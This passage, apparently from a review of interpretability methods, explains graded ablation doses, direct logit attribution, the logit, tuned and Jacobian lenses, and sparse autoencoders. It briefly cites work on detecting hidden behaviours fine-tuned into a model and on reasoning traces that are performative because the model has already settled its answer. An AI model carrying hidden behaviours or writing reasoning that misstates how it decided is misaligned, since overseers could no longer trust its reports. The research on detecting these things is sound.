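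Suppose a core neuron has an activation of *a* on one statement and *a′* on its partner, with a midpoint of *m*. If a researcher replaces the activation with a value *v*, the dose is:

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

With activations of 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, and the doses are as follows:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose λ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | the neuron's normal activation |
| 4 | 0 | no information about which statement it is |
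| 2 | −1 | the activation for the partner statement |
| 0 | −2 | zero ablation, which goes well past the partner's value |

In this example, zero ablation does much more than remove the neuron's signal. An average can also miss the neutral point. If the average activation over many statements is 4.5, replacing the 6 with it gives a dose of 0.25. For another pair of statements with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same average gives a dose of 2.5. Using one replacement value for every prompt therefore gives different prompts very different doses. In the name-completion circuit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that averaging gives a dose outside the natural range of −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8% for name mover 9.9.

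The team then measured how much a later component contributes at each dose:

1. Hold the core at the chosen dose on the original statement and record the margin.
2. Apply the same rule to the partner statement, which puts the core equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Record the later component's activation there.
3. Return to the original statement, keep the core at its dose, give the later component the recorded activation, and see how far the margin falls.

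The fall is the component's contribution, E. A positive E means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Within the natural range, the preprint proposes a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. A component with a positive γ is a relay, whose contribution rises and falls with the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

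One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an "own" value of about −1.79 and a γ of about −1.16, so the line predicts a contribution of −2.95 logits in the intact model and −1.79 when the core is neutral. Removing the core's signal therefore seems to recover 1.16 logits through this neuron, even though the neuron still opposes the right answer. At a dose of −1, the line predicts −0.63, and the measured value was about −0.5.

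### How well the dose account holds up

Of the 81 directions (single neurons or similarly small parts of a head or MLP layer) that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The preprint describes all 68 as following its law, but a nonzero slope shows only that a direction responds to the dose, not that the response is a straight line. Better evidence for a line comes from held-out doses. The team fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. These predictions had an R² (1 is perfect) between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

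This supports a smooth, roughly proportional response over a sudden switch, but the straight line is only an approximation. A quadratic curve predicted the same held-back points with about a sixth of the line's squared error. For most directions, the line fails beyond −1, where the response levels off.

For GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues applied the doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the last two layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Most of the others were backup name movers. One of the seven, head 11.6, is not in Wang and colleagues' list of 26, so six of the nine heads measured from the original circuit followed the law.

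Of the three remaining heads, two barely responded. The contribution of the third, the other negative name mover, 11.10, followed a curve. This curve became nearly straight when the team controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers, which suggests that much of the core's influence on 11.10 passes through 10.7. With so few heads, the results are somewhat fragile. When the team left out the measurements from the intact model, two of the seven heads no longer qualified, and a head in an earlier layer qualified even though the name movers cannot affect it.

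One of the seven counterweights is head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues class as a name mover. Like a backup head, it contributes more when the other two name movers contribute less. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation. The difference between a name mover and its backup may therefore be largely one of degree.

The preprint also warns against inferring a component's role from the words it promotes. The team chose directions whose most promoted or suppressed tokens included words for truth or falsity, but many of these directions had almost no effect on the answer in the intact model, or opposed the right one. For example, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B that promotes "wrong" lowered the margin for the right answer by 0.72 logits on false statements, where we might expect it to help, and by 1.42 logits on true ones.

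### Does self-repair have one explanation?

Rushing and Nanda credit normalisation with a substantial share of self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in three counterweights they checked. All three also switched from opposition to support at large enough doses, which rescaling can't cause. These findings appear to conflict, but the two studies intervened differently. Deleting a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, but moving a neuron towards its value on another statement doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation is a real influence when researchers delete components, and say their check does not cover that case.

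The studies disagree about whether self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues say that it does, and that each counterweight was already opposing the core before the ablation. Their account could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, because replacing an activation with one from random text amounts to giving a random dose. But they didn't repeat those experiments on ordinary text, and they acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive until an ablation switches it on. If normalisation also contributes when researchers delete components, the claim that self-repair has a single explanation seems too strong.

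Their evidence is also narrow. Most of it comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and from directions the team chose because the vocabulary associated with them was readable. Other components could have a quite different ratio of counterweights to relays.

Graded interventions are still more informative than a single deletion. They can distinguish a component that responds in proportion to the dose from one that switches on, and they put different prompts on a common scale. They also show whether a component supported the answer at first or only came to support it as the dose changed. However, a researcher needs a natural partner for every prompt and must already know which upstream component to vary. Both requirements are easy to meet in name completion, where swapping the two names produces the partner and earlier work had identified the name movers, but much ordinary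 text has no obvious partner.

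## How much of the output can be credited to each component?

Ablations are hard to interpret partly because ablating one component changes how the rest of the model behaves. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem by not intervening on the model. It takes each component's output on an ordinary run and calculates how much that output adds to a particular logit.

### Splitting a logit into parts

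Because the final residual stream is a sum and multiplication by W_U is linear, we can unembed each term separately and add up the results. The normalising step in between is not linear, because the number it divides by, S, depends on the whole stream. But once the model has run we know S, and if we hold it at that value, each component contributes a definite amount to the logit of a token t:

contribution = (γ ⊙ c) · u_t / S

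Here, c is the component's output at the final position, and u_t is the token's vector in W_U. The normalising step also multiplies each entry of the stream by a learned weight. γ is the list of those weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative constraints on language models backfire, uses this formula with whole attention and MLP layers as the components. The contributions of these layers and the embedding add up to the token's final logit. The formula needs minor adjustments for GPT-2 Small, whose normalising step first subtracts the average of the stream's entries and also has a learned offset. We can subtract the average for each component separately, and the offset adds a fixed amount to each logit.

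Suppose the residual stream has two entries instead of 768, and only components A, B and C write to it. The unembedding vector is (2, 1) for "Mary" and (1, 2) for "John", and the learned weights are all 1. The three outputs add up to (7, 1). S is the root mean square of 7 and 1, which is 5.

| Component | Output | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
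| A | (6, −4) | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | (5, 5) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | (−4, 0) | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

B adds the most to the logit of "Mary", but it adds just as much to "John", so it has no direct effect on the choice between them. C lowers both logits but lowers "Mary" more, so it directly makes the answer, "Mary", less likely relative to "John".

### What the name movers write

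In GPT-2 Small, the name movers correspond to A and the negative name movers to C. Path patching had already identified both kinds of head, but the paths it tested could pass through later MLPs, and direct logit attribution leaves those paths out. To measure what the heads write, Wang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding vectors of the two names on 500 prompts. For the name movers, the results correlated at above 0.81 with the head's attention to each name. The negative name movers showed the same pattern with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues left out the division by S because ways of approximating it were complicated and gave similar results.

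In separate work, McDougall and colleagues ablated the different routes from the negative head 10.7 to the output on ordinary text, and found that most of the head's effect on the model's loss came through the direct route.

### Testing a head from its weights alone

If W_OV is the product of a head's value and output matrices and e_t is the vector for token t, then attending only to t makes the head add the following to the logits, before normalisation:

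W_U · W_OV · e_t

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the head copies, t should be near the top. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers for copying this way, taking e_t from the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of W_OV, so a high score meant strong suppression. The attended name was then among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

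McDougall and colleagues tested head 10.7 on the entire vocabulary without using any prompts. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer to get e_t. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to one token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

The check was necessary because the weights describe an idealised case. By layer 10, the vector at a position also holds what earlier layers have added, and a head usually spreads its attention over several positions. The test also doesn't show when the head attends to a name. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that a polysemantic neuron's weights are hard to interpret on their own, because they describe direct effects in every context, while the neuron contributes to different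 features in different contexts.

### Listing the tokens that a feature promotes

An SAE feature also has a fixed direction, d, so we can multiply d by W_U and sort the vocabulary by the result. The feature promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom. In the two-entry example, a feature with the direction (1, −1) scores 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". If its activation is 3, it adds 3/5 = 0.6 to the "Mary" logit and subtracts 0.6 from the "John" logit. A stronger activation makes these effects larger without changing their order, so the same list applies to every prompt. If the SAE reconstructs the activations of an MLP's neurons, we have to multiply d by the MLP's output matrix before multiplying by W_U.

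The list is only a rough guide to what the feature does. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested the equivalent directions for neurons and for attention channels, which are the 64 numbers that a head multiplies by its output matrix. In the first two thirds of the layers of six models, these directions were no closer to any token's unembedding vector than random directions were. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, which has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, the tokens that a component helped to predict ranked on average around the 86th percentile of its list, and only a third were in the top 1%. Someone who read only the first ten tokens would therefore miss most of the tokens that the component helps to predict.

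SAE features may do better, since researchers train them to be more specific than neurons. But even a clear list of promoted words doesn't establish that a component plays a role in the task. Ahmad and colleagues found directions that promoted words for truth or falsity but had almost no effect on the answer.

### Effects that the sum leaves out

Removing a component also changes S, so the split doesn't predict exactly what the model would do without it. In the example, the split predicts that deleting C will raise the logit difference by 0.8, from 1.2 to 2.0. But the stream then becomes (11, 1), S rises from 5 to about 7.8, and the logit difference is only 1.28. The example exaggerates the problem because its stream has only two entries, and a single head is a much smaller part of a real stream. Using the logit difference also reduces the problem, since a 2% change in scale moves a difference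 of 3.56 by only 0.07, but moves a logit of 15 by 0.3.

A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out the effects a component has through later components. Reversing the signals from the S-inhibition heads is enough to make the model prefer "John", yet none of these four heads stood out in Wang and colleagues' test for direct effects on the logits. A researcher who relied on attribution alone would find the heads that write the name but miss the S-inhibition heads, which determine which name is written.

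Direct credit generally favours late layers, since their effects pass through fewer later components. In Oskin's main model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 components with the most credit had a similar effect in both halves, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

### Outputs that later layers erase

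Attribution also assumes that what a component writes stays in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads in each layer. To measure how much of a head's output **b** is present in the stream **a**, they used the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

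A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains. For head 0.2, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed about 91% of its output. When the team subtracted head 0.2's output from what these heads received as values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to that output. The removal may be a form of memory management, in which later components clear space in the stream for new information.

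The contributions still add up to the right logit because the erasing heads get negative credit, but the individual contributions are misleading. On ordinary text, the six heads cancelled on average about 61% of what head 0.2 seemed to add to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which the model's prediction was a token that head 0.2 appears to promote. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution gave the head substantial credit, but that credit stayed about the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. Four other heads with high credit lost much of it in the same test. The researchers conclude that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these predictions.

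The replacement test shows that the head favours "bottom" regardless of the prompt. This constant push could still affect the answer if nothing cancelled it, so the case against crediting head 0.2 also depends on the evidence that its output is erased. The team recommends adding activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers, so that constant pushes average out. Wang and colleagues' prompts already have different correct answers because they use randomly chosen names.

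It is unclear how common this kind of erasure is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in several open-weight models and found an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so their contributions partly oppose each other. The effect was absent in GPT-2. A follow-up, *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), also measured negative values in ten models but reports that some late pairs of layers do not cancel, which matters because late layers receive most of the direct credit. Neither result rules out erasure of a particular head in GPT-2 Small, since an average over whole layers could easily hide it.

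### When most of the contributions cancel

Much more cancels out when we divide the model into neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the downward contributions to a predicted token's logit totaled a median of seven times the net contribution, which means 8 units pushing the logit up and 7 pushing it down for every unit that remains. In Oskin's main model, the downward total was 20 times the net, or about 21 units up and 20 down.

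This makes it hard to say how many components produce a prediction. Oskin ranked the 46,080 components of the main model by contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The median was 53 when the total was the net contribution, 11,974 when it was the sum of the positive contributions, and 23,971 when it was the sum of all contributions regardless of sign. For GPT-2 Small, the first count was 81 and the last was 21,390. The count also depends on the unit used. Treating each head as one component, instead of 64 channels, reduced the first median from 53 to 24.

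Oskin prefers the net contribution and argues that the opposing contributions are mostly a side effect of how the model moves and organises information. These opposing contributions look much the same for any token. In GPT-2 Small, the downward push on a token that was narrowly outscored was 0.86 times the upward push, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token and 1.01 for a random one. About half of the total came from components' average activations, which don't depend on the prompt.

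This is reasonable evidence that most of the opposition is not aimed at particular tokens, but it doesn't justify ignoring every negative contribution. Head 10.7 lowers the logits of specific words for a reason that McDougall and colleagues described and tested. Oskin's analysis could miss a head like this, because it splits each head into channels and reports medians over many contexts. The small count also depends on assuming that the negative contributions cancel the positive contributions of other components and not those of the 53. If there are about 21 units of positive contribution for each unit of net contribution, the 53 components supply only around 4% of the positive total. They account for 90% of the prediction only under that assumption, and we can't determine from the sum which contributions cancel which.

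### What needs an intervention

Oskin therefore tested the ranking by removing components. Removing the highest-ranked ones changed the prediction far more often than removing the same number at random, which rarely changed it. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top 16 was enough to change the median prediction. The ranking finds components that the model depends on, but is less good at predicting how much the model depends on them. In the main model, removing a group lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the group's combined contribution, a shortfall Oskin attributes to self-repair.

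The ranking is a poor guide to which components can produce the token by themselves. Oskin searched for small sets of components that still produced the same token when every other neuron and attention channel at that position was set to zero. The search succeeded on 115 predictions, with a median of eight components. When Oskin kept the same number of components from the top of the ranking, the model produced the right token only 7% of the time. The highest-ranked components produce the answer directly, but they often need inputs from components that receive little direct credit.

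Direct logit attribution can show how much a component's output favoured one name over another on a given prompt, without any intervention on the model. It doesn't show what a head reads. Researchers need ablation to show that the model depends on the component, and path patching to show that the component acts through another one. If the component's output might be the same on every prompt, or might be erased by later components, they also need to change its input and check whether the answer changes.

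## What does an intermediate activation say when it is decoded into words?

Direct logit attribution unembeds what one component adds to the residual stream. Researchers can also unembed the whole stream partway through the model, which gives a ranked list of words for that layer and position. This is useful when a circuit is supposed to compute something that never appears in the text. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might first compute "spider" and then use that to produce "eight". A high rank for "spider" in a middle layer is some evidence for the first step. The strength of that evidence depends on how the decoding method, known as a lens, accounts for the remaining layers.

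### Unembedding the stream early

The simplest method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate residual stream, h, as if it had come out of the last layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here, norm is the model's final normalising step. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied this formula to GPT-2. In a 48-layer version of the model, the earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers decoded to words of the right part of speech, and the middle layers often decoded to something fairly close to the final prediction.

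A reading covers only one position, though. When a prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. The model had apparently stored the word at another position and retrieved it late.

As nostalgebraist points out, the lens didn't have to work. A model could rotate its residual stream at every layer without losing any information, and the intermediate vectors would then make no sense when unembedded. This is less likely because each layer adds to a running total, which makes it easy for the model to leave existing directions unchanged, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

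The logit lens fails on some of the open language models tested in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often just the last token the model had read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities that the lens gave each word over many texts differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differs from one about 75 times its size by only 0.0068 bits.

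Part of the problem also arises in zero ablation, because the logit lens in effect sets the output of every later layer to zero. The other part is that the same information may lie along different directions in different layers.

### A rotation that misleads the lens

Suppose the stream has only two entries, and the unembedding vector is (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". At a middle layer the stream is (0, 2). The layers above turn every vector a quarter circle clockwise, so (x, y) becomes (y, −x). They do this by adding (2, −2), which leaves a final stream of (2, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the logits are:

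| | Vector to unembed | "Mary" | "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Logit lens at the middle layer | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Lens that applies the rotation first | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The logit lens gives the wrong name, although the middle layer already contains the information needed to get the right one. The corrected lens multiplies the middle stream by a matrix J with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). J describes how each entry of the final stream changes with each entry of the middle stream.

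In a real model the later layers do much more than rotate the activation, so researchers have to estimate a suitable matrix. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both estimate one, but they optimise for different things.

### Training a lens to match the output

For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The constant makes up for what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for changes of direction. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better on every model tested.

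A trained lens could rely on information that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia-410M for the directions that mattered most to the lens. They then replaced the residual stream's value along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered to the lens but not to the model. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from other text. The lens's predictions and the model's tended to shift in similar ways, and the shifts matched more closely than with the logit lens.

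These tests support the tuned lens as a guide to where the final prediction comes from, but they don't show that its top word represents an intermediate step. If a middle layer represents "spider" and the model usually goes on to produce "8", a lens trained to match the model's output should give "8" at that layer.

### Measuring what an activation disposes the model to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead calculate how a small change to the activation would affect the end of the model. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian, and they average it over many contexts:

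J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The average covers a thousand prompts resembling the model's training text, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. A word can therefore score highly because the activation makes the model more likely to output it several tokens later. Each layer has its own J, and setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of the experiments, the team stopped the derivative at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

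The averaging is meant to separate the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce from how the model uses it on one prompt. As a result, the lens can only pick up what the later layers do fairly consistently. In the two-entry example, suppose the later layers turn the stream clockwise in half of all contexts and anticlockwise in the other half. The two Jacobians cancel, so J is zero and the lens gives no reading, even though the information reaches the output every time.

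### Swapping one concept for another

Each word in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, the row of W_U J that belongs to it. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors to replace one concept in an activation with another:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two lens vectors, and multiplying h by the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each vector in h. σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

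In one experiment, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely words in 88% of trials, even though the team had chosen only replacements that started outside the top ten.

This is not very surprising, since the team built lens vectors from their effect on the model's words. The more informative test used concept vectors obtained without the lens. To get each one, the team recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector as a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights. They call the set of activations that a few lens vectors can build in this way the J-space. The part of a concept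 vector inside the J-space held only 6–7% of its variance, but swapping along this part was far more effective than swapping along the remainder.

A second experiment used facts that take two steps to recall, like the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps made the answer implied by the new concept the model's top answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The team then repeated the split with 90 prompts, this time estimating the vector for each unspoken concept from several prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

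| Direction of the swap | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step facts: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The 59% and 5% in the naming experiment come from changes that the team rescaled to the same size. In the original concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, so the comparison may understate the remainder's effect. A related test partly addresses this concern. The team injected a concept into the prompt and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even when the team made it several times stronger.

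Gurnee and colleagues take the last row of the table to mean that the remainder acts through the J-space. However, holding the lens amounts at their original values also keeps the original concept in place, and that concept still favours the original answer. The remainder might have a larger effect if the original concept were absent.

The two-step swaps might also have worked because the lens vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap could have changed the answer directly. To test this, the team swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

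The swaps also failed fairly often. In a broader test, the team replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital or language. The correct answer for the new word came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly, and number words did worst. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions it uses for them don't match the lens vectors of the number words.

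### Which lens recovers more?

In the appendices, Gurnee and colleagues compare the three lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. They counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top words at any layer, and they varied how many top words counted. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and word associations, but substantial for prompts involving other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors.

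One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave word fragments until the later part of the model. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through, with "Mars" lower in its list. Its training objective would lead us to expect it to skip steps in this way. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts, probably because the next token there was a full stop or a line break. However, it was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

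The count accepts a match at any layer, which gives each lens many chances, and it doesn't penalise irrelevant words. The causal comparisons are more convincing. On two-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's direction also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models.

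*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on its final answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. The model counted as committed when the lens gave the right answer a probability above 0.3. In four combinations of model and benchmark, the tuned lens led to the same yes-or-no verdict at least 99.2% of the time. This doesn't show that the choice of lens hardly matters in general, because the task is about the final answer and a lens that skips the intermediate steps can do just as well. Agreement can also be high because one verdict is much more common than the other. Patchscopes, a less closely related method that inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it, agreed with the logit lens on only about 75% of steps.

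*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) independently tests the Jacobian lens. The researchers gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, prompts that contained a false statement. One asked how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. The model accepted the falsehood on 29 of 125 prompts. The researchers then checked whether the true answer appeared among a lens's top ten words anywhere in layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32.

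The Jacobian lens found the true word in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21. In all four cases where they disagreed, only the Jacobian lens found it, but four is too few for the difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.125). A cutoff of 25 would also have removed the difference, because the true word in those cases ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. The comparison gives no false-positive rate for either lens, which matters because "France" might bring "Paris" into the list by association, whether or not the model was going to use it.

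The two lenses performed about equally well in interventions. Removing the false word's direction in the same layers brought the true word into the answer in 13 of the 25 cases with the Jacobian lens and 12 with the logit lens (p = 1.00). Gurnee and colleagues report a causal advantage for the Jacobian lens, but the two findings may be compatible. Layers 19 to 29 run from roughly 60% to 95% of Minerva's depth, and in Sonnet 4.5 the two lenses grow increasingly similar over that range. Davide and Collovà also fitted their lens on only 100 sequences, but that is probably not the main reason for the difference, since ten were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the others in Sonnet 4.5.

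The advantage of the Jacobian lens was also uneven in a study of fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, various hidden behaviours and tried to identify them by decoding the changes in its weights. Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the typical layer's ranking of the relevant word in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

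Petrowitsch and colleagues got better results with a refinement called the J++-lens, which improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, who designed it, sort activations into eight clusters and average the Jacobian separately for each, so Jacobians from contexts where the later layers behave differently are less likely to cancel out. They then weight the clusters so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps in a set of practice tasks. Recovering the steps of similar tasks is therefore weaker evidence that this lens works than it would be for the original, which uses no such examples.

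### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

In the late 2010s, researchers built a large catalogue of information that trained classifiers could find in activations, according to a history of the field by Barez and colleagues. Like those classifiers, a lens can pick up information that the model doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues show in one experiment.

They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. "Spanish" appeared among the lens's top words about equally often whatever the task was. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked to name a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted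 into the Spanish text. The model's answer therefore depended on the word in only some of the tasks where it appeared among the lens's top words.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. The team gave the model text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue it, the model has to track line length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have had some record of the width in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the task was to report the width or compute with it.

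Using an ordinary classifier, Davide and Collovà report a similar gap between what can be read from an activation and what the model uses. They trained the classifier to tell true premises from false ones, using facts not in their main test, and at layer 10 it was right 77% of the time. Removing the direction it relied on corrected none of the model's 25 wrong answers. Removing the lens vector of the false word corrected 11, according to human annotators, and removing a random direction corrected none.

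They conclude that being able to decode information from an activation doesn't imply control over the model's output. That is true in general, but their test of the classifier is not entirely fair. They removed its direction in layers 19 to 29, where the classifier was right only about 61% of the time. The classifier also detects falsehood in general, so removing its direction wouldn't necessarily lead the model to the right name.

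### Concepts without a word, and layers without a reading

All three lenses rank single tokens. A concept that takes several tokens to write can appear only in pieces, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as "prompt" and "injection". The reader has to realise that the pieces belong together. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limitation explains some of their failed swaps, and they have experimented with vectors for longer phrases. The rankings also don't show how concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model had just computed how many legs a spider has or was only representing all three concepts.

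Both problems would arise in the name-completion circuit. A lens is well suited to the names, which are common enough to have their own tokens. But the S-inhibition heads mainly signal how far apart the two mentions of "John" are, and no single word means "the name that many positions back". A lens could show both "Mary" and "John" at the final "to" without revealing the signal that determines which one the name movers copy.

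In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the lenses gave meaningful words. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely because of its constant b, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the activation being decoded. In the first third of Minerva, the Jacobian and logit lenses disagreed on ten cases, with one doing better on six and the other on four, which looks more like noise than an advantage for either.

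Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that an averaged Jacobian can't translate. If the same boundary applied to GPT-2 Small, all three duplicate-token heads would be in the unreadable layers, since the last of them is in layer 3. Even in the later layers, some of the top words make no sense to the researchers.

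### From a reading to a circuit

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that first identifies the spider and then recalls how many legs it has. If the lens shows "spider" in a middle layer and the prompt doesn't contain the word, that supports the claim that the information is present. The order in which words appear can add to this evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, and activation patching confirmed that the model depended on them at those depths.

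A successful swap supports a stronger claim. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, so the later layers must use the direction as a representation of an animal when they compute the number of legs. If the swap had only stopped the model from answering 8, it might just have damaged something. The change to 6 is evidence of the representation's role, at least on the prompts where the swap works.

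The swaps don't show which heads or MLP layers wrote "spider" into the stream or which ones read it, because the team made them at every token position and usually over a range of layers. To find the writers, a researcher could ablate each candidate and check whether "spider" disappears from the later readings. To find the readers, the researcher would have to make the swap only in one component's input, as in path patching, and see whether the answer still changes to 6. A model might also have a second route from webs to eight legs that never represents the spider in a form the lens can read. Such a route could explain why some swaps fail, as about 30% did in Sonnet 4.5. Another possible reason is a poor match between the lens vector and the model's own direction.

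## How do sparse autoencoders make a circuit testable feature by feature?

A sparse autoencoder learns directions, called features, from a model's activations. Unlike a lens, which can only translate activations into words from the vocabulary, it can also pick out information that no single word expresses, such as the fact that a name appeared earlier, just after "and". Researchers can then build circuits from features instead of whole heads and layers.

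### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which uses z to build an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = b + D z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. The list z is usually much longer than h. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation has entries.

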